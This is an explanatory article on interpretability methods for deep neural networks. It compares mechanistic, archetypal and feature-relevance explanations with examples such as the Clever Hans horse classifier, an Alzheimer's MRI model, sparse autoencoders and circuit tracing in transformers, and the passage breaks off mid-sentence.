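# What explanations of deep networks are for: mechanistic, archetypal and feature-relevance explanations compared

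## What is a deep network, and what can be explained about it?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a brain scan or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure then uses examples to set the numbers that govern the arithmetic. Because nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network reaches its answers, researchers have developed many techniques for explaining those answers after the fact. This field is called interpretability or explainable AI.

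### From voxels to class scores

A network that sorts inputs into classes is a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, which may represent words or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a scan. It outputs one number per class, called the class score, and the program picks the class with the highest score.

Inside, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, the network consists of units in successive layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function:

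$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}\,a_k + b_j\Big)$$

Here a_j is the unit's activation, the number it passes on. The weights w_jk and the constant b_j come from training. A common choice for g keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a function like this, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights 0.5 and −1.5, and constant 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 1.5 + 1, so the activation is 0.5. If the first input rises to 2.1, the activation rises to 0.55. This rate of change, 0.5 per unit of input, is the gradient of the activation with respect to the first input. If the inputs are instead 2 and 2, the sum is −1, which g turns into zero. Small changes to the first input then have no effect, so the gradient is zero. A gradient therefore describes a network's response near one input, and it can be quite different at another.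 Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces it, and repeats.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, a classifier built to tell the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. The team had 990 scans of each kind. A scan enters the network as a grid of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, nearly ten million numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 neighboring voxels. The layer has eight sets of 27 weights and applies each set at every position in the scan. Seven more layers of this type follow, and every second layer halves the grid along each side.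 Then come a layer of 16 units and a final layer of two, one for each class. The team's first design had 42 million weights, far too many for 1,980 scans, so they cut it to 0.3 million. On scans from which software had removed the skull, the smaller network averaged about 82 percent accuracy.

### Why the formula is not enough

Anyone with the file of weights can recompute every activation, but the arithmetic is very long. The first layer of the Alzheimer's classifier takes about two billion multiplications per scan, which would take a person 67 years at one per second. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a transparent model, in the strictest sense, as one whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time. Lipton adds that a weighted sum over thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree also fails this test, though these are simpler kinds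 of model, and that a compact neural network might do better than either.

Patience alone would not help much in understanding a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand, define a network that can learn to recognize objects. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network in its millions of weights, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the trained network does not compress into a short description. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, which allows 255,168 different games, but nobody has found comparably short rules for Go. Much of what people know about the world also follows from no general principle. Balloons, for example, are rubber or foil and often in the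 hands of children or clowns, and a system that knows such facts has to store them one by one.

That argument gives reason to doubt that a network has a complete description short enough to hold in mind, but it does not rule out short, true statements about one part of a network or one of its decisions. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open that someone will find a better language for describing networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that has since recovered the internal steps behind particular behaviors, such as modular arithmetic in small models, but it still summarizes the general situation as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

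### Right answers from a photographer's tag

Understanding a model matters even when its answers are right. The standard example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that compiles statistics about local patterns in an image and then takes a weighted sum of them. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks true horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60 percent for the deep network and 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector classifier, according to an appendix to the study's preprint.

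The team then computed how much each pixel in individual photographs contributed to the horse score, and overlaid the results as a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small source tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

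A heatmap alone can only raise the suspicion that the classifier relies on the tag. Editing the images confirmed it. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognizing the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy could not have revealed this, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behavior a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

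The deep network passed the horse test but had a different flaw. It accepted only square inputs, so the software padded each photograph at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method changed its output strongly. People who inspected its heatmaps by eye missed the flaw, and the team found it only by having a program group large numbers of heatmaps by similarity.

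### Three questions about one brain scan

Suppose a neurologist runs a patient's scan through the Alzheimer's classifier and it returns "Alzheimer's disease". She might want to know any of these things:

- How does the network compute its answer?
- What does it take a typical patient's scan to look like?
- What in this scan led to this diagnosis?

The questions match the goals that Farahani, Fiok and colleagues (2022) used to sort explanation methods in *Explainable AI*, a review of neuroimaging. Answering one leaves the others largely unanswered, even though they sound similar.

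Tinauer and colleagues investigated which parts of the scan mattered to the network. Their heatmaps put most of the relevance at the outer edge of the brain, the contour that appears when software strips away the skull. To check this, they retrained the network on scans reduced to pure black and white, which removes the texture of gray and white matter but keeps the shapes. Accuracy on skull-stripped scans stayed between 78 and 82 percent. On ordinary scans with the skull in place, it was only 71 percent, but converting those scans to black and white at the strictest threshold raised it to 78, so the network seems able to use other sharp outlines too. Tinauer and colleagues compare the result to the horse tag, but the parallel is loose. A photographer's tag has nothing to do with horses, while Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker.

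Even if the neurologist accepts all that, she still does not know how the network gets from the brain's edge to a diagnosis. It might in effect be estimating total volume or responding to a few indentations over one region, and both could produce similar heatmaps. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, and that scores for input features show which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. She also does not know what a typical case would be for the network. Tinauer and colleagues averaged their heatmaps over many scans, which shows where relevance tends to fall, but not what tissue there would make a scan look most like Alzheimer's disease.

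For that, she could have a program search for the input that gives the highest Alzheimer's score. Montavon and colleagues call the result a prototype of the class. It may not resemble any real scan, and if a disease takes several forms, one prototype can't represent them all. Her patient's scan could differ from the prototype almost everywhere and still get an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

Montavon and colleagues consider an obvious fix, which is to search for a typical scan that is also close to this patient's. If x₀ is the patient's scan, the search adds a penalty of η‖x − x₀‖², so candidates x farther from x₀ score worse. With a small η, the search returns much the same prototype as before. As η grows, the result moves toward x₀, until the search returns the scan the neurologist started with and she learns nothing. They conclude that one then has to ask instead which features of x₀ make it representative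 of the class.

A full account of the computation would come closest to covering everything, because the weights determine both the prototype and how the network processes any single scan. But someone would still have to run the search to find the prototype, and trace this patient's voxels through the layers to say anything about her. The weights themselves are already available and have the same drawback.

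### Words for describing an explanation

A local explanation concerns one input, like the heatmap of a single scan. A global explanation concerns the network's behavior on all inputs or on a whole class, like a prototype. Local explanations generalize poorly to other inputs. Lipton warns that a gradient-based map may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

An explanation is post hoc if someone derives it from a trained network without altering the network. The alternative is to design the network to be interpretable from the start. For example, a concept bottleneck model must route its computation through concepts that people chose in advance, so that they can read its intermediate results. This distinction is about when interpretability is introduced and does not determine what an explanation is for.

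A model-agnostic technique requires only feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs, so it works on both a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier. A model-specific technique uses the model's internals, such as its weights, activations or the order of its layers.

The last and most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and it is dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible-looking justification, and mistakes it for the real basis of the prediction.

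An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model, so asking users whether it helped does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words; when it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions than they would without any, but none of the highlights accurately shows what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They hold built-in explanations to the same standard, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be tested.

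Every explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample that refutes it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats explanations as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations, and counts usefulness to the reader as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

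How to measure faithfulness depends in part on the question. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rest on the assumption, often unstated, that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. These tests therefore treat a technique as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for the two models. That standard is reasonable for the neurologist's question about what in the scan mattered, at least if "mattered" means affected the output, because two networks that agree on every possible scan also agree on what happens when someone alters a voxel. The standard would be a mistake for her question about how the network computes its answer, because the two networks may compute it differently, and faithful explanations would then have to differ too.

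## Which goals of explanation have been distinguished?

The neurologist's three questions are based on a classification by Farahani and colleagues, who wanted to sort explanation techniques by the goal of the explanation rather than by whether a technique needs access to the network's internals or covers one input or many. The scheme is a good starting point, but they did not apply it consistently. Other researchers have divided the field differently, sometimes using the same words for opposite things.

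### The three goals in the 2022 review

A functional approach, which Farahani and colleagues also call mechanistic, aims to reveal how a network's algorithm works by examining the representations the network has learned. It might show how the filters in successive layers support the network's decisions. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image.

An archetypal approach looks for an input that is a prototypical example of a class. Their simplest example is activation maximization, which searches for such an input starting from a random one. They also mention generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new images that resemble their training data.

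The remaining goal, called post hoc or relevance explanation, is to determine which aspects of one input make it likely to belong to a class. Relevance methods are divided into feature ranking, perturbation and decomposition.

Feature ranking scores input variables by importance, often so that researchers can keep only the highest-scoring ones. Farahani and colleagues say little about it except that such methods are old and that researchers have debated their value for medical images, which have very many variables.

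Perturbation methods change the input, or in some cases the model's weights, and measure how much the output changes. If a patient's scan gets an Alzheimer's score of 10 and masking one region lowers the score to 7, the method assigns that region relevance in proportion to the drop of 3.

Decomposition methods divide up the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes shares of the score backward, layer by layer, to the voxels. The shares in every layer add up to the score, so the voxels of this scan would split the 10 between them. The drops from masking need not add up to 10. For example, if two regions carry the same evidence, masking either one alone may change the score very little.

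The review covers only relevance methods. Farahani and colleagues searched eight databases and search engines and found 357 papers, or 263 without duplicates. Screening left 126, and a full reading left 78, published between 2005 and 2021. Of these, 37 percent introduced techniques or theory, 42 percent applied them to medical images, and 21 percent were reviews or perspectives. The team rated 22 studies good, 50 fair and 6 weak, using a checklist that the Cochrane Collaboration designed for clinical trials. Most of the checklist's criteria were unclear or unreported in these papers.

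The review proposes the three-way scheme but does not test it, so the case for the scheme depends on whether its distinctions are sound. The review does not report whether independent readers would agree when sorting techniques by goal. The team also did not collect mechanistic and archetypal work against which to check those two categories.

### Where the scheme breaks down

The main problem is the term "post hoc". Farahani and colleagues require that post hoc methods not affect the trained model's performance, and contrast them with "model-based" approaches, which "alter the model to allow for mechanistic (functional) or archetypal explanations".

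Their own example of an archetypal explanation, activation maximization, contradicts this, because it changes the input and leaves every weight as it was. Montavon and colleagues present it in a tutorial limited to post hoc methods. Farahani and colleagues selected studies of post hoc techniques, and the 78 they included contain the 2009 paper in which Erhan and colleagues proposed activation maximization.

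The claim also fails in the other direction, because some post hoc methods alter the model. They list class activation mapping, which highlights the image regions behind a decision, as post hoc. But according to their summary, its inventors removed a network's fully connected layers to make it work, which preserved most, but not all, of the network's performance. A perturbation method that changes weights also alters the model, though only during the test.

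"Post hoc" properly refers only to timing, so researchers can pursue any of the three goals post hoc. Engineers can also design a network to supply relevance scores from the start. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of attention networks, which learn how much weight to give to different parts of the input or of their internal data. These weights show which information passes through the network, so they can serve as a kind of explanation with no post hoc step.

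Researchers still disagree about what "post hoc" means. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) counts mechanistic tools as post hoc, along with methods that score input features. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a separate field and keeps "post hoc" for methods that explain individual predictions, much as Farahani and colleagues do. The term can therefore refer either to when an explanation is produced or to its goal.

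The subdivision of relevance methods also has problems. The review's table of methods omits feature ranking and lists only perturbation and decomposition. Gradient methods appear under perturbation. This is defensible because a gradient measures the response to a very small change, although a program can calculate it without changing any input.

The table's placement of prediction difference analysis under decomposition is harder to defend. The review describes the method as hiding parts of an image and assessing the resulting prediction, which takes at least 20 minutes per image. This makes it a perturbation method. Someone who relied on the table might expect the method's scores to add up to the network's output, but prediction difference analysis doesn't guarantee this.

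### Three meanings of "functional"

Farahani and colleagues use "functional" as a synonym for "mechanistic", while Montavon and colleagues use it to mean the opposite. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues define functional understanding as characterizing a model's black-box behavior, without trying to explain its inner workings or internal representations. Farahani and colleagues summarize the tutorial in their review and correctly note that it contrasts functional with mechanistic understanding, but they don't mention that their own usage conflicts with this.

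*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) also contrasts functional with mechanistic interpretation, and its method makes the difference precise. For Wetzel, a functional interpretation identifies the concept by which a network relates input to output, and many different mechanisms can implement the same concept.

Suppose a network has learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. Its output then depends only on the squared distance from the center, g(x) = x₁² + x₂². But the network may represent this quantity in a distorted form, f(x) = φ(g(x)), where φ is some unknown invertible function. By the chain rule,

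$$\nabla f(x) = \varphi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x)$$

so the gradients of f and g lie along the same line at every point, whatever φ is. Wetzel's program calculates the direction of the network's gradient at many points, then searches for a short formula whose gradients have the same directions. For any network that had learned the circle, a successful search would return x₁² + x₂² or something equivalent, regardless of the weights. This would tell a scientist what the network computes and nothing about how.

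In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook use "functional" in another sense, taken from the life sciences. They describe a system's functional organization as the way its relevant parts work together to produce its behavior, and say that researchers uncover it through mechanistic explanation.

One example is CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found units that responded both to images of a thing and to written text about it. This finding let them explain the error and predict similar ones.

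The two traditions mean different things by "function". In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, the sense closest to Montavon and colleagues and to Wetzel. In biology, the function of the heart is its job in the body, and Kästner and Crook are interested in the jobs of a network's parts. Farahani and colleagues, who write about learned representations and filters, are closer to the biological sense.

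"Mechanistic" has a more stable meaning, though still not an exact one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying neural networks' inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The goal of mechanistic research is therefore fairly clear, but the criteria for meeting it are less clear.

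### How other researchers divide the field

Most other classifications separate accounts of a network's mechanism from accounts of a single decision. They disagree mainly about where archetypes belong.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it. Answering the "what" question means finding properties of the mapping from inputs to outputs, for example that rotating an image never changes the answer. They propose to express explanations as rules of this kind and to measure a rule's faithfulness by how often it correctly predicts the network's response. The "how" question concerns the network's internal mechanisms. Under this division, archetypes and relevance scores both address the "what" question, since they describe the mapping but not the steps inside the network.

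Lipton also distinguishes two categories, transparency ("how does the model work?") and post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). Post hoc explanation includes both images that a program has altered to excite chosen units and maps of the pixels that matter in one picture. He adds that the categories overlap, because some post hoc techniques try to uncover what individual parameters do, which he considers a matter of transparency. Mechanistic research on trained networks mostly does this, so it fits both categories.

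Montavon and colleagues set mechanism aside and give the other two goals different names. They define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a class, to something a person can make sense of, such as an image. They define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision about one example. Their "interpretation" roughly matches Farahani and colleagues' archetypal goal, and their "explanation" roughly matches the relevance goal. Few other authors use the words this way.

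Gilpin and colleagues place archetypes closer to mechanism. They distinguish explanations of processing, which explain why a particular input leads to a particular output, from explanations of representation, which describe what information the network contains. They compare the first to tracing a program's execution and the second to examining its data structures. They put techniques that find the input to which a unit responds most strongly under representation and heatmaps under processing, although "processing" might suggest an account of the internal steps. Their third category, explanation-producing systems, contains networks built to be easier to explain, so it concerns how networks are designed more than what is explained about them.

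Gilpin and colleagues suggest different tests for different categories of explanation, so a technique placed in the wrong category could be judged by the wrong test. For explanations of processing, they suggest checking how closely a simplified model matches the original, or whether a heatmap agrees with the results of covering each part of the image in turn. For explanations of representation, they suggest checking whether a part of the network can help solve a different task, or whether it reveals a bias that researchers planted.

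In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) distinguish four kinds of content an explanation can have: learned representations, individual predictions, overall model behavior, and representative training examples. Like Gilpin and colleagues, they count prototypes as explanations of learned representations.

The category of model behavior does not obviously fit the division into mechanistic, archetypal and feature-relevance explanations. It includes the program that grouped heatmaps by similarity in the Clever Hans study. The program found four groups among the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two involved the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. Each heatmap is a relevance explanation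 of one picture, but the groups show strategies the classifier uses across a whole class. The groups are not archetypes, because no single input represents them, and they do not reveal the classifier's computation.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that one can analyze an information-processing system at three levels. Zednik derives four questions from these levels and illustrates them with a program that assesses the risk of a loan:

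- **What** does the system do? The answer describes which risk score it produces for each combination of inputs, such as income and date of birth.
- **Why** does it do this? The answer relates the system's behavior to regularities in the world, such as a link between low income and missed payments.
- **How** does it do this? The answer describes the intermediate states between input and output.
- **Where** does it do this? The answer locates those states in physical hardware.

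Zednik distinguishes "what" from "why" questions, which the relevance goal combines. A heatmap answers the "what" question by identifying the pixels that mattered. It answers "why" only if a person can recognize something in those pixels, such as a handwritten 2 or a cloudy sky. If a network relies on a pattern that people have no name for, the heatmap may be accurate without answering "why". None of Zednik's four questions is about finding a typical member of a class.

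In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take a more radical view from philosophy of science, arguing that neural networks are already explainable. One can explain an output by listing the units and their activities, just as a biologist explains protein synthesis by listing molecules and what they do. Adding more units makes the explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for instance by restricting it to one patient. They regard heatmaps as local, approximate interpretations.

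This account fits the neurologist's situation, since she could have all the weights and understand no more than before. It also suggests that some disputes about whether networks "can be explained" are about whether people can understand the explanations. But it does not identify which easier explanation she should ask for, and the three goals are an attempt to answer that question.

The classifications correspond roughly as follows, judging by the examples that each work gives.

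| Source | Mechanistic | Archetypal | Feature relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farahani and colleagues | functional | archetypal | post hoc |
| Fong and Vedaldi | how | what | what |
| Lipton | transparency, in part post hoc | post hoc: visualization | post hoc: local explanation |
| Montavon and colleagues | mechanistic understanding (set aside) | interpretation | explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | mainly representation | representation | processing |
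| Samek and Müller | learned representations | learned representations; representative examples | individual predictions |
| Zednik | how; where | no counterpart | what; sometimes why |
| Erasmus and colleagues | explanation, before any interpretation | no counterpart | local, approximate interpretation |

Classifications of explanation methods often conflict. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) compares its own classification with one based on processing and representation, and finds that each splits up methods that the other groups together. It concludes that a method's category depends on how one looks at it.

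### What an explanation is about, and what it is for

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which can refer to what an explanation is about or to what someone wants to do with it. Samek and Müller similarly separate the specific question a method answers from the use people want to make of the answer. Farahani and colleagues use "goal" in the first sense when they distinguish explanations of the network's mechanism, of a class as the network represents it, and of one decision. Trust, debugging, recourse and scientific discovery are goals in the second sense, and each can be pursued with more than one of these kinds of explanation.

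Zednik's example of a loan program shows that explaining one thing can serve several purposes. Suppose someone computes how much each input contributed to one applicant's risk score. A bank teller could use the result to find a wrongly formatted date of birth. A developer might learn that the program doesn't need some of its inputs, and a regulator might discover that it penalizes people born abroad. A hacker could use the same result to work out which input to falsify.

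A correct explanation can also serve one person's purpose while exposing a problem for another. Lipton discusses credit scores that depend partly on the ratio of a person's debt to their credit limit. A rejected borrower who learns that this ratio hurt their score can improve it by requesting a higher limit and spending the same amount. The explanation gives the borrower recourse, but it also shows the lender that the score can rise without any change in the borrower's ability to repay.

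Some purposes determine what an explanation must describe. Kästner and Crook argue that safety in high-stakes uses requires an account of the mechanism, because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive, and explanations of past decisions do not show how it will handle new ones. They accept that such an account takes far more time and expertise, and may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. However, their argument is about prediction, and someone who only wants to contest a single loan decision may not need to know the mechanism.

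Other purposes are too vague to determine what an explanation should target. Lipton points out that "trust" might mean confidence that a model is accurate, comfort with a model one understands, or willingness to give up control to it. In the last case, it matters which examples the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where people also make them, people lose no accuracy by handing over the decision. Checking this requires comparing the model's errors with people's, but it may not require an explanation.

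The same technique can also serve different goals. Activation maximization produces an archetype when applied to a class score, but gives a clue about the mechanism when applied to a unit deep inside the network. This is why *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) counts early work on visualizing units as mechanistic. Kästner and Crook describe a team that used such images to label units in an image classifier, including some that seemed to detect curves. The team had to trace the connections between units and test them on natural and artificial images before it could say how the network detected a curve.

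## How does the network compute its answer?

Researchers can study a network's internals by recording activations and describing the patterns, or by changing activations and observing the effect on the output. Only changing activations shows what the output depends on. Farahani and colleagues include both methods under the goal they call functional or mechanistic, and the first study they cite for it is descriptive.

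### Comparing a network with a brain

That study is *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014). IT is the inferior temporal cortex, which humans and other primates use to recognize objects. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte wanted to know which computer models of vision represent objects the way IT does.

One approach would be to match units in a model to measurements in a brain. But some of the models had almost three million units, the brain data consisted of hundreds of responses, and fitting a map between the two takes a lot of extra data. Representational similarity analysis avoids this by first comparing pictures with each other. For pictures i and j, the team took the patterns of activation a_i and a_j that they produced in one layer and computed

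$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

where r is the Pearson correlation. Suppose a layer has three units, and a cat gives activations of 1, 2 and 3, a dog 2, 4 and 6, and a cup 3, 2 and 1. The cat and dog patterns rise together, so r is 1 and their dissimilarity is 0. The cat and cup patterns run in opposite directions, so r is −1 and their dissimilarity is 2.

The team did this for every pair of 96 pictures, half of them faces and bodies and half inanimate things, which gave a 96 × 96 dissimilarity matrix for each layer. Brain scans of four people who saw the same pictures gave matrices of the same size, so the matrices can be compared however many units or voxels they came from. The team compared them with a rank correlation, which is high if pairs of pictures that are relatively dissimilar in one matrix are also relatively dissimilar in the other.

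They tested 37 model representations. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs matched human IT best. Its correlation with IT rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, then fell to 0.13 in the last layer, which holds the class scores. A combination of 27 other models, which had learned from at most 884 labeled pictures, reached 0.17. Because brain scans are noisy, even a perfect model would score only somewhere between 0.26 and 0.48. The deep network reached 0.38, within that range, after the team trained three extra classifiers on its seventh layer (one separated animate from inanimate things, for example) and weighted the classifiers and layers to fit the brain data. They scored the result on pictures left out of the fitting.

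Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte conclude that explaining IT requires features trained with category labels. But the deep network also differed from most of the other models in its design and number of training images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for a mechanistic analysis. It must examine the model's internals, such as its activations, components or weights, and it must make causal claims, which means intervening on those internals and observing the effect. Representational similarity analysis meets only the first criterion. The seventh layer separates animals from objects to some degree, but nobody changed that layer to find out whether the network needs the separation to recognize a cat. The last layer might not use it. The three extra classifiers don't test this either, because they read from the network without altering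 its answers.

Researchers could test whether the network uses the direction along which animals and objects differ by removing it from the seventh layer and checking whether the class scores change. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. A probe shows only that the information is present, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the network.

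*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, distinguishes a narrow technical meaning, which requires a causal claim, from a broad one that allows any exploration of a model's internals. The 2014 study is mechanistic only in the broad sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard than Barez and colleagues do, requiring a causal chain from beginning to end with no unexplained gaps. Their definition, as summarized in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also requires the explanation to refer to real entities within the model and yield testable predictions. Accounts of large models nearly always have gaps, so their standard works better as an ideal than as a way of sorting studies.

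### From a behavior to a circuit

Most mechanistic research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for each possible next token. For every token it maintains a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which each layer adds something. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the information at each token separately. If h₀ is the initial list for the input and h_L the list after L layers, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

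$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask what each one did. A typical investigation goes like this:

1. Choose a behavior narrow enough to measure. For example, a model that writes Python code should close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.
2. Find the parts of the network that affect this behavior.
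3. Work out what those parts represent, which may mean breaking their activations into simpler features.
4. Propose a computation. Researchers usually express it as a circuit, a small part of the network's full wiring diagram, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.
5. Test the proposal by intervening, preferably with predictions made in advance.

Steps 2 and 5 rest on the same calculation. Let m(x) be the quantity of interest for input x, such as the score for a double quotation mark minus the score for a single one. Let a be the activation of some component. The effect of replacing a with another value a′ is

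$$\Delta = m(x) - m(x;\, a \leftarrow a')$$

In an ablation, a′ is zero or the component's average activation over many inputs. In an activation patch, a′ is the component's activation on a different input x′.

Suppose text that opens with a double quotation mark gives m = 4, and the same text with a single mark gives m = −4. A researcher runs the first text through the model but replaces one unit's activation with its value from the second, and m falls to −3. The patch changes m by 7 out of a possible 8, so this unit carries most of what the model uses to tell the two texts apart. Setting the unit to its average might instead give m = 0, meaning the model no longer favored either mark.

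The choice of a′ matters. A unit may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the behavior. Its average is a more typical value, but using it erases all the information the unit carried. A patch changes only what differs between two inputs, so its result depends on how well the second input is chosen.

Ablation can also test whether a whole circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. The circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior remains intact when everything else is ablated.

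### Breaking activations into features

Step 3 is hard because many units respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units by assigning each concept a direction across many units. Barez and colleagues caution that this is unproven for large language models, and that units can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough units to give each concept its own.

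A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the original network. The encoder E turns it into a list of feature activations z, usually several times longer than h. The decoder D rebuilds h by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy, and 𝔼 is the average of the bracketed expression over activations from a large body of text.

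Training penalizes the size of feature activations instead of the number of active features. Penalizing the number would be more direct, but it does not change when an activation changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. With a penalty on size, the autoencoder could halve every feature activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

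Even then, the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If h consists of a single feature with strength 1, the autoencoder minimizes (1 − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the feature comes out at 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

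Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and for image models they can also use activation maximization to generate an input. The label is a guess, and its errors can be hard to see. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else.

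### Tracing a fact through Claude

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the step that produced them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a related model, the transcoder, which is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. In the paper's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Replacing every MLP layer with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to study than the original.

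For a given prompt, the team draws an attribution graph of this replacement model. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms that stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The edge from node s to node t has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. If a feature has activation 2 and connects to another with weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The contributions flowing into a feature add up to its total input. This works only because the team holds some parts of the model fixed, including the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other one. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behavior explained by a fifth, but often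 still leaves tens of thousands of edges.

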